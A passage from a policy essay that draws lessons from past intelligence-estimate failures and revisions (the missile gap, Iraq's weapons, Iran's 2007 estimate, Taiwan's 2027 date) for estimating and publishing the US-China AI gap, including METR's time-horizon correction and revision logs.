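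| Nuclear: aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" think they are probably for conventional weapons |
| Chemical: quality of evidence | "We have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile" | Omitted |
| Chemical: size of stockpile | Probably at least 100 metric tons, possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |

Most agencies thought Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department disagreed, and its view should have counted for a lot because it employed the government's centrifuge experts. Readers of the public white paper learned that some specialists disagreed but not which ones. On chemical weapons, the white paper omitted the warning about weak evidence and replaced a fivefold range with a vaguer and more confident phrase.

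Even the classified version of the estimate, which included the caveats, was wrong. The agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons, although they admitted knowing little about the stockpile. UN inspectors had left in 1998, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had no sources of their own inside the weapons programmes after that.

Analysts relied heavily on satellite images of trucks that looked like those Iraq had once used to move chemical weapons. A presidential commission later pointed out that some of the apparent increase in activity might have come from satellites photographing the sites more often.

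Congress authorised the use of force a week after the white paper came out, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The government released the State Department's dissent that July. American inspectors searched Iraq and found no stockpiles. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and that the aluminium tubes were for artillery rockets.

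In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that most of the main judgments in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. It also found that removing caveats from the unclassified version had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public.

A review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reached a similar conclusion about a dossier the British government published in September 2002. That March, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's main assessments, had called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In his foreword to the dossier, Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

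Butler thought the committee's judgments went to the outer limits of the evidence but not beyond. However, the dossier made the intelligence seem fuller and firmer than it was, and having the committee's name on it strengthened that impression.

Butler also noticed that analysts were overreacting to past mistakes. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear bomb than Western agencies had thought. Analysts who were determined not to miss another programme began to assume the worst. Other people repeated their worst-case estimates without the caveats, so they came to look like ordinary estimates.

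### Missing evidence and worst cases

Missing evidence contributed to all four disputes. Estimates of AI have a great advantage here because outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, which nobody in Washington could do with a Soviet missile in 1960. A large error about such a model is therefore unlikely to last long.

Outsiders still can't test models that a rival hasn't released or hasn't yet built. The worst errors in the missile gap estimates were about what the Soviets would build next, and AI forecasters face the same difficulty in predicting future models.

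Forecasting from inputs is particularly risky. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. Someone forecasting from chips alone would probably have expected a much larger gap, just as the CIA expected poor ore to hold back the Soviet bomb. Forecasters who expect chip controls to slow China should look for and take seriously evidence like the Bitterfeld calcium, such as a new Chinese model that seems to need more computing power than its developer is thought to have.

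People also make worst-case assumptions about AI, particularly about what outsiders can't see. Qian describes Americans who accept that China trails on benchmarks but ask whether the benchmarks miss something, or whether China has a secret advantage. These are fair questions, but people repeat Team B's mistake if the lack of evidence for an advantage makes them more worried about it. Planning for the worst case is often sensible, but a publisher should label it as the worst case and give its probability next to the most likely case.

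Analysts can also underestimate a rival, as the CIA did in 1949. It thought that export controls were working and that espionage hadn't helped the Soviets. An American forecaster might make the same two mistakes about China's access to chips and model weights.

### Interests and lost caveats

Many people who comment on the AI race have something to gain from it, as the Air Force did in 1960. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. After the 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". Palantir and Scale AI had both pushed this message while the Defense Department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

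These interests are a reason to check a claim but not to reject it, since a company that sells AI to the military may still be right about China. People who want to slow AI development also have a reason to believe that the American lead is large. If the models have been released, a sceptic can rerun the tests instead of arguing about motives.

Caveats also disappear when people repeat an AI estimate. CAISI's eight-month estimate came from 16 benchmarks and a statistical model, but headlines and speeches usually keep only the number. This is easier to correct than it was in 2002, because CAISI published the details on the same day as the figure. Americans who read the Iraq white paper had to wait nine months to see the State Department's dissent. Readers of ODNI's annual threat assessment still can't see whether any agency privately disagreed with its sentence on China's AI.

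### Is the AI gap a new missile gap?

Two articles from October 2026 compared the AI race to the missile gap, but for different purposes. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who think slowing American AI would let China win are misreading Beijing's capabilities. According to Minval, a news site that summarised the other article in Russian, Foreign Policy argued that Washington is measuring the wrong thing, because it concentrates on how capable the best models are while Beijing judges success by how widely its economy uses AI. The article recalled that in 1957 the Air Force used estimates of Soviet factory capacity to forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960.

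The comparison is most useful against claims that China has already caught up. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Sputnik and DeepSeek's model were real achievements, but neither showed that the rival had overtaken the United States. Chinese models still trail American ones almost two years after DeepSeek's release.

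The missile gap comparison works less well against measurements of the lag. In 1960 many Americans believed in a Soviet missile lead that didn't exist, and the official projection of Soviet missiles for the next year was at least 35 times too high. CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI all find an American lead in AI, and their estimates mostly differ by a few months. A critic who called their results a new missile gap would have to show that the tests are badly wrong. Foreign Policy's argument doesn't depend on that, and the magazine accepts that the best Chinese models are a few months behind.

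Foreign Policy's case for looking at how widely people use AI is stronger, because a country whose best models trail a rival's could still gain more from AI. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined. By mid-September 2026, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

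But adoption is hard to measure too. China's official plan aims for 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it isn't clear what the percentages refer to.

Foreign Policy's *Who's Winning the AI Race?* (2023) pointed out that working out who leads in AI is much harder than counting warheads. Once satellites could see the launch sites, the argument over missile numbers was nearly over. AI models are far easier to inspect, but two people can examine the same model and disagree about what its scores mean for national power. Progress in AI is also harder to hide, because private companies lead its development, while states had a near-monopoly on rockets.

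### Do famous failures show how often estimates fail?

All four cases are famous because something went wrong, so they don't show how often estimates fail. The four failures could come from 40 estimates or from 4,000. They also don't show whether estimates are usually too high or too low, since an estimate that leads to a war gets more attention than one that proves slightly low. Studies that score every forecast in a set, like the one of Canadian intelligence analysts, are much better evidence of accuracy.

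Famous failures show how an error can happen, such as when the public version of an estimate omits a dissent. A publisher can guard against that error without knowing how common it is. These failures are also well documented, because governments investigate disasters more thoroughly than successes.

Some forecasts from the missile-gap period were accurate. In September 1961 the agencies forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force expected about 250. The Soviets had 91. In May 1961, when estimates of the current force were still much too high, a CIA briefing forecast 200 to 400 launchers by mid-1964. A later estimate by the agencies, published by the State Department, put the number for that date at 205 to 235. Few people remember these forecasts, although analysts made them about the same missiles and within two years of the mistaken ones.

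## What happens when a published estimate is revised

The argument over the missile gap soon faded after US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers in September 1961. Their revised estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, issued in 2007, started an argument, even though its main finding has held up well.

### The Iran estimate of November 2007

In 2005, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). They released no summary, but the judgment became public anyway. In late 2006 they began an update, which Congress also wanted. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes a nearly final draft from early June 2007 that reached essentially the same conclusions and needed only the approval of the agencies' heads.

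Then the agencies received important new intelligence, which the government has not published. Analysts worried that Iran had planted it, so they checked it against older reports and reconsidered those reports. The finished estimate was 140 pages long, with 1,500 source notes and an annex on other ways to interpret the new information.

The key judgments began with the finding that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". A footnote limited "program" to designing and building a weapon and to secret work on uranium, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian.

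That exclusion mattered because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium as well as a design, and getting the uranium takes longer. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Iran was still running its declared centrifuges, although the UN Security Council had demanded that it stop and had imposed sanctions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2007) released the new judgments with a comparison to the old ones.

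| Question | 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What does Iran intend? | It is determined to develop nuclear weapons (high confidence) | It halted its weapons programme in 2003 (high confidence) but is at least keeping the option open (moderate to high confidence) |
| When could it have a weapon, or the uranium for one? | A weapon is unlikely before the early to middle 2010s | Enough uranium probably between 2010 and 2015; late 2009 is possible but very unlikely |

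The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to have enough uranium for a weapon before 2013, and all the agencies accepted that it might not have enough until after 2015. The agencies had changed their minds about Iran's work on the weapon itself, but had barely changed their estimate of how soon it could have the uranium.

### Why officials published it

In October 2007 Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, made it policy to keep key judgments classified. The agency heads met on 27 November and began by deciding not to release these. President Bush overruled them the following weekend, and the government published the key judgments on Monday 3 December.

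Treverton gives several reasons for the reversal. The United States had used its earlier assessments to persuade other countries to pressure Iran, so officials felt they should tell those countries about the change. They also expected a leak. "Everything leaks," Vice President Dick Cheney said that week. Because the 2005 judgment was already public, members of Congress would compare it with the new one and might accuse the White House of hiding good news about Iran.

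The official explanation was that the agencies' understanding had changed and the public needed an accurate account. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Congress, in the law that required the estimate, had asked for an unclassified summary.

By then it was too late to write a summary for the public. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, felt he couldn't rewrite the key judgments, because Congress already had the classified version and would notice any difference. After the trouble over the Iraq white paper, even a helpful clarification might have looked like manipulation. So the public read sentences that analysts had written for officials who already knew that enrichment was the main problem.

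### How the White House, Israel and Iran reacted

At the press briefing, Hadley first discussed Iran's secret weapons work. Reporters asked why the government had been wrong for two years and why the president had exaggerated the threat. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, agreed that Iran had apparently stopped its weapons work in 2003 but thought Iran had since resumed it.

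Bush later called the estimate's opening sentence "eye-popping" and wrote that the estimate had a big impact, "and not a good one". He thought European, Russian and Chinese interest in new sanctions had faded. Phillips (2008) also argued in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* that the release had set back American efforts to contain Iran, and complained that the published summary left out the evidence. The Security Council still adopted another round of sanctions in March 2008.

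This reaction was ironic, because the agencies attributed Iran's halt mainly to international pressure, which was an argument for keeping the pressure up. Thomas Fingar, who had chaired the National Intelligence Council when it produced the estimate, defended it in a speech quoted by the political blog Emptywheel (2009). He did so by noting that many people had previously thought only force could keep Iran from a bomb.

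### Was only the presentation at fault?

Treverton concludes that the analysis was careful and that its presentation caused the trouble. The later record mostly supports this. Intelligence leaders repeated the main findings through early 2012, and new information tended to confirm them. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with some work continuing until 2009. The uranium forecast also looks about right. By 2015 the Obama administration thought Iran could produce enough uranium for one weapon within two or three months if it chose to.

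But the opening sentence also expressed more confidence than some contributors to the estimate had. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons programme. The agencies were also less sure about mid-2007 than about 2003. FPRI's *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008) noted that they had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the work by then. Critics reasonably asked how long the agencies would take to detect a restart, since they had taken four years to detect the halt.

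Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, questioned the explanation for Iran's halt. American forces had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq, so fear of invasion might have influenced Iran more than diplomacy did. If so, policymakers using the estimate would have less reason to think sanctions alone could work.

The defence is therefore largely right about the facts but too generous about the key judgments as a whole, because deciding which question to answer first is part of an analyst's job. The agencies' new standards required them to draw attention to changed judgments, so they put the halt first, and readers learned what was new before they learned what was most important. An opening such as "Iran could still have enough uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, although it stopped designing the weapon in 2003" would have given readers both in one sentence.

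McConnell later concluded that he would try never to release key judgments, and would write them with their full context in case somebody did. Including the context is the more useful lesson, since he had already tried to keep key judgments private and that had failed within a week. Treverton likewise advises analysts to assume that key judgments will become public and to warn the White House before a major change. Hadley suggested a pie chart with each slice sized by a question's importance, so enrichment would have had a bigger slice than weapon design.

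In 2009, Congress asked for a report every two years on the nuclear ambitions of certain states instead of another National Intelligence Estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010).

### The dispute over Iran in 2025

The distinction between deciding to build a weapon and being able to build one caused trouble again in 2025. In March, Tulsi Gabbard told Congress that the agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

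In June, as Israel bombed Iran, reporters asked President Trump about Gabbard's testimony. "I don't care what she said," he replied, insisting that Iran had been very close to a weapon. Three days later he said she was wrong. She then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one, and accused the media of taking her testimony out of context.

Gabbard's March and June statements can both be true, because a country can be close to a weapon without having decided to build one. But Trump had rejected the March judgment without publishing evidence against it. Readers could not tell whether the agencies had learned something new, Gabbard had changed her emphasis, or Trump simply disagreed.

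On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" them. Two days later, CNN and other outlets reported a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggesting that the attack had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. The White House called the assessment wrong, and officials stressed that it was preliminary and made with low confidence. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, then said new intelligence showed that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years.

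A first damage estimate is likely to change, because analysts make it before they have good photographs or reports from the ground. The figures may also measure different things. Iran might resume enriching uranium somewhere within months and still need years to rebuild the plants it lost. None of the public statements set out a single threshold that would let readers compare the figures.

In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon did not tie the dismissal to the leaked assessment, but analysts could easily connect the two. If they fear punishment for an early estimate that displeases the president, they may write vaguer ones or wait until they know what he wants to hear.

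### How a readiness goal for Taiwan became a forecast

A published date can also change its meaning without anybody revising it. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who led American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the Chinese threat to Taiwan could become real "in the next six years", or by 2027. In 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said that President Xi Jinping had told his military to be ready to invade by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year.

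Commentators dropped that qualification and began to write of a "Davidson window", and many people came to expect a war in 2027. A readiness goal describes what a government wants its forces to be able to do. An invasion forecast also assumes that the forces will meet the goal and that their leaders will then choose to fight.

Reuters reported on 1 October 2026 that US officials now think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely. The agencies had already assessed in March that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027, so officials were not retreating from a forecast of an invasion that year, although the report can sound that way. If 2027 passes peacefully, people may still accuse the agencies of a false alarm. People could easily make the same mistake about the agencies' sentence on China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, treating it as a forecast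 and calling it a false alarm if China isn't leading by then.

"Increasingly unlikely" also gives no earlier probability, so we can't tell how much officials have changed their estimate. Some of the change should have come from the passing of time alone. With no other news, a 20 percent chance in March 2021 of an invasion by the end of 2027, spread evenly over the period, would have fallen to about 4 percent by October 2026.

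### METR's correction of March 2026

Corrections to AI measurements are less dramatic, but people can misread them in similar ways. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "50 percent time horizon". This is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by making their fitted curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the error and reports that the correction lowered some of those horizons by up to 20 percent.

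METR fits a curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had included a penalty on steep curves. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are commonly used to avoid fitting random noise, but this one affected the results.

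Suppose a model completes two-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, or odds of four to one. With β = 1, its horizon is 2 × 4 = 8 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.8 and the curve still passes through the same point, the horizon rises to 2 × 4^(1/0.8), or about 11.3 hours. For a weak model that completes only 20 percent of two-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 30 minutes to about 21. The mistake therefore inflated the horizons of the strongest models the most.

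Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model METR had measured. Aigazine, an AI news site, had reported its horizon as about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. After the correction, the estimate for the same model was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The correction could still change a forecast about a rival. An imaginary rival with a three-hour horizon that doubles every four months would need about nine months to reach 14.5 hours but only eight to reach 12. Its forecast date would move about a month earlier, even though neither developer had done anything.

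METR also checked for other possible mistakes. Using only unpublished tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven hours, and allowing for errors in estimated task lengths might cut it to between seven and eight. Reasonable alternative methods mostly gave lower horizons than METR's standard method, but their results stayed within its very wide interval.

A correction of 20 percent is small compared with that interval. Readers who took 14.5 hours as exact might feel that METR had misled them, but METR had warned them of the uncertainty by publishing the range. About six weeks before the correction, a lead researcher on the original study wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstated how precise the measurements were.

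*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes METR's intervals for being so wide that those for GPT-4 (March 2023) and the plainly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially. If a test can't separate models released 15 months apart, people shouldn't read much into small differences between two recent models.

METR has tried to narrow the intervals by adding tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the total rose from 170 to 228 in January, and the number of tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

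### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, have forecast when AI from any developer will match top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Their revisions also affect forecasts about a rival, because adding the rival's lag behind the leader to the leader's date gives the rival's date. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records their median dates, by which they think there is a 50% chance that such AI will exist.

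| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 early in the year, 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported the later dates at the start of 2026. The Guardian reported in a headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The group replied that it had never been confident about 2027, and that several articles had compared the year it had previously considered most likely with its new median estimate.

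The most likely year and the median year can be years apart in a single forecast. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the remaining 45 percent over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50 percent. A reporter who mistook the second figure for an update of the first would report a three-year delay, although the forecast had not changed.

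Still, the newspapers had the direction right, since Kokotajlo's median did move later, by two to three years, between April 2025 and January 2026. The scenario's title, *AI 2027*, also contributed to the confusion. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 by the time they published it, but they kept 2027 in the title.

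In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had switched to METR's new set of tasks, added recent models and shortened its estimate of how long time horizons take to double. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought the milestone would require from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

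The dates moved slightly earlier again in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to forecast the milestone, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their programmers. It also changed the forecasts to assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Someone who compares the August dates with earlier ones may therefore be comparing forecasts made under different assumptions.

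They also graded *AI 2027*'s predictions about China. The scenario had put the best Chinese models about six months behind at this stage, which they considered basically right, though Epoch's index suggested about four months. It had also predicted that Beijing would merge its AI projects and give priority to acquiring chips, but they saw no sign of this. Grading the predictions separately shows that a forecast can be right about a rival's capabilities but wrong about its government's choices.

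Forecasters outside the project also revised their estimates. In January, a METR researcher predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, the researcher raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) includes the old forecast and its range, so readers can see how outdated it had become within weeks.

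### Splitting a change into its causes

An estimate can change because the rival has sped up or slowed down, because the estimator has learned about something that happened earlier, or because the estimator has changed how they measure progress. Readers usually assume that the rival's pace has changed. Estimators can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and recalculating the forecast.

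Suppose that in January 2026 a research group estimates that a rival's best model can complete four-hour tasks, and that this length doubles every six months. Reaching 32 hours would take three doublings, or 18 months, so the group forecasts that the rival will get there in July 2027. In July 2026 the group makes three changes to the forecast.

| Change | Rival's level in January 2026 | Doubling time | Forecast date | Effect |
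|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 4 hours | 6 months | July 2027 | |
| New method: correct a scoring mistake | 2 hours | 6 months | January 2028 | 6 months later |
| New evidence: the rival already had a better, unreleased model | 8 hours | 6 months | January 2027 | 12 months earlier |
| Real change: chip controls slow the rival from July 2026 | 8 hours | 6 months, then 9 | April 2027 | 3 months later |

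The forecast moves three months earlier overall because the group had underestimated how far the rival had already got, even though the rival has slowed down. A newspaper might wrongly report that the rival is speeding up.

The size of each effect depends on which one the group calculates first. If the group had applied the slowdown to its original forecast first, the rival would have had two doublings left in July 2026 instead of one, and the slowdown would have added six months instead of three. A group should therefore choose an order and keep to it. Correcting the method first is sensible because it puts the old and new evidence on the same scale.

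In Iran's case, the real change happened in 2003, but the agencies didn't get the evidence for it until 2007. Iran hadn't suddenly become less dangerous in December 2007, although some of the reaction implied it had. The forecast for its uranium stayed about the same.

METR's March correction was purely a change of method. The AI Futures Project listed its reasons for revising its estimate in April but did not say how many months each one contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from better models. UK AISI's finding that the cyber gap had narrowed is easier to interpret because the institute used the same tasks throughout.

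### Does revising an estimate destroy trust?

Officials often fear that changing a published estimate will make them look incompetent. Experiments on public trust suggest that the damage depends on how certain they sounded before. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments on Covid-19 science with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in projections could raise support in the short term, but a later reversal could shrink that gain or reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty also lowered trust in some contexts.

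An estimator therefore loses a little trust by adding caveats, but may lose more by leaving them out and revising the estimate later. Accepting the small loss makes more sense for a publisher that expects to revise its estimates every few months.

Revisions can also mislead people who still trust the source. The psychologists Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen found in 2015 that when experts changed a probability, people expected the next change to go in the same direction. Someone who saw Kokotajlo move his median from 2028 to 2030 might have expected him to move it to 2032 next, but he moved it earlier.

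A good forecaster's revisions shouldn't follow a predictable pattern. Suppose a test result due tomorrow is equally likely to raise a forecast to 90 percent or lower it to 50. Today's forecast should be 70 percent, the average of the two. If the forecaster expects to move to 80 percent tomorrow, the forecast should be 80 percent today. A long run of small changes in one direction can be a sign that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, though three or four in a row could easily be chance.

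These experiments didn't involve intelligence agencies or forecasts about a hostile country, where people's political views may matter more. In 2007 opponents of war welcomed the new estimate on Iran and many supporters of a tougher policy distrusted it, which suggests that both sides were judging the conclusion as much as the agencies' honesty. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, suggested that the agencies might have wanted to restrain the president. Such critics would probably have objected less to a revision that made Iran look more dangerous.

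Refusing to revise an estimate is also risky. If the agencies had hidden their new judgment and somebody had leaked it, people could fairly have accused them of letting the public believe something they no longer believed. On balance, the evidence supports revising promptly with a clear explanation, but it is too thin to show how much trust this would preserve.

### What a revision log needs

A revision log lets readers check the explanation for a revision against the old figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a web page with a dated list of changes and a separate view of the results from before METR added new tasks in January. The entry for 3 March 2026 reads, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." This is direct but does not give the size or direction of the change. METR published a detailed note on the correction 17 days later.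 The entry for 8 May added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The AI Futures Project had to reconstruct much of its own forecasting history. It inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 median of about 2070 from a forecast on a prediction website that gave a 30 percent chance by 2040. Lifland wrote that he had forgotten why he moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. A log kept at the time would have preserved the reason. Memory is a poor substitute because people tend to remember their old forecasts as closer to what later happened.

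Each entry should give the date, the old and new figures, and how much of the change came from new evidence, a new method or events since the last estimate. It should also record any change to the question, such as a new threshold or the AI Futures Project's decision to assume no government slowdown. If possible, the publisher should rescore old results with the new method and show the original figures beside the new ones. An agency with secret sources may have to give its reasons in broader terms, but it can still publish the old judgment and say which parts have not changed.

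## Who should publish, and in what form

Readers need a revision log and also need to know what a publisher gains from an estimate, because American officials have used similar estimates of the lead over China to argue for very different policies.

### One lead, several conclusions

In mid-2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead of China" in AI models and warned against "excessive regulation" (Fox Business, *China closes gap in AI model development*). When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." According to News Anyway, a small news site, he blamed state regulations, proposals to make developers get approval before releasing frontier models, and opposition to new data centres.

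The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks about K3 but thought American immigration policy was an even bigger problem. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the British and American cyber tests of K3 as proof of US leadership. Sacks was reacting to the coding leaderboard and Lutnick to the cyber tests, so anyone who heard only one of the two men would have had a misleading picture of the model.

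In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). That is the top of Sacks's range, but Sullivan used it to argue for safety. He thought the most important race might be to avoid "a race to the bottom", in which both countries are too intent on winning to take precautions. He didn't think China was ready to agree to slow frontier development, but he expected that the two countries would eventually have to negotiate.

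President Trump claimed a much longer lead. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he told reporters that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he gave the lead as his reason for not opening American AI to China. He also said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

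Trump's estimate of the lead is two to six times the one Sacks gave in 2025, yet both men opposed slowing down. Either estimate can support that position, because a country with a short lead has no time to waste and one with a long lead has less need to bargain. But if a speaker would support the same policy whether the lead was three months or eighteen, the estimate isn't their reason for supporting it. A reporter could usefully ask the speaker how long or short the lead would have to be to change their mind.

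Speakers can also choose which lead to talk about. Sacks put Nvidia about two years ahead of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips. Sullivan said China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. A speaker can quote the lower figure to reassure an audience or the higher one to argue for tighter controls.

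### How much time would regulation cost?

Sacks's argument also depends on how much regulation would slow American developers, which he didn't quantify. If safety rules slowed them by 10 percent and China kept its pace, they would make what used to be 10.8 months of progress in a year, so their lead would shrink by 1.2 months. At that rate, a three-month lead would last two and a half years, and a six-month lead five years. If the rules only delayed each release by a month, the lead would shrink by one month and no further.

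China might also slow down, since its developers learn from American models. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further and argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". This is plausible for rules that set developers back a few percent, but much less plausible for government approval with no deadline, which could delay a model for longer than the lead. How far a particular rule sets developers back therefore matters at least as much as the size of the lead, and far fewer people publish estimates of it.

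### What developers gain, and what the law lets them publish

An American developer that says China is close behind can ask for stricter chip controls, lighter rules for itself and more government contracts. But the same claim may worry its investors. The investor Gavin Baker called K3 bad news for start-ups that sell closed models, because cheaper competitors reduce what they can charge. A company raising money has a reason to say its rivals are far behind. It might tell Congress that a six-month lead is dangerously small and reassure shareholders that the same lead is comfortable, so it helps to check whether it gives both audiences the same figure.

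Chinese developers have mixed interests too. Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but claimed that it beat their second-tier models on coding and other tasks. The admission is more believable than a boast because Moonshot could lose customers by making it, though it may also have helped calm officials in Washington.

The law also affects what one company can publish about another. In the United States, the Lanham Act allows a company to sue a competitor for advertising that makes false or misleading statements of fact about its products. Courts usually don't treat opinions and vague boasts as statements of fact. A developer that says "we think they're about a year behind" therefore takes less legal risk than one that publishes a specific test score and gets it wrong, though unfortunately the score is more useful to readers. European Union rules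 allow advertisers to compare themselves with a competitor if the comparison is objective and covers verifiable features. A developer can protect itself in both places by publishing its test settings so that the rival can repeat the test.

Forecasts about a competitor's next model are riskier if they rely on private information. A release date from the competitor's former employee might be a trade secret. If two developers exchange their own release dates to improve a shared forecast, they could draw scrutiny from competition regulators, who may treat such exchanges as a way to coordinate. The developers could instead give their dates separately to an outside group that publishes only combined figures.

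Contracts can also restrict who publishes. Since the 1980s, some database companies have used licences that forbid customers to publish test results without permission. These "DeWitt clauses" are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests had embarrassed Oracle. If AI developers used similar clauses for closed models, outsiders could still test open-weight models but would find it harder to publish comparisons with closed ones.

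Developers are better placed to publish dates for their own models than for their rivals'. Anthropic knows exactly when one of its internal models first passed a test, but outsiders usually have to guess this from the release date. If several developers reported those dates under the same rules, forecasters could measure how long each one holds models back before release.

### Five forms of release

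A government that has an estimate can release it in several ways.

| Form | Who sees it | Who can check it | What it gives away | How the publisher revises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | A few officials and members of Congress | Other agencies with access | Little, unless someone leaks it | Quickly and in private |
| Classified report with a public summary | Officials see all of it, the public only the summary | Outsiders can check only the public evidence | Clues in the wording and in later changes | In the next report, if there is one |
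| Published measurement without a forecast | Everyone | Anyone who can run the model and the tests | Which skills the testers measure | By rerunning the tests |
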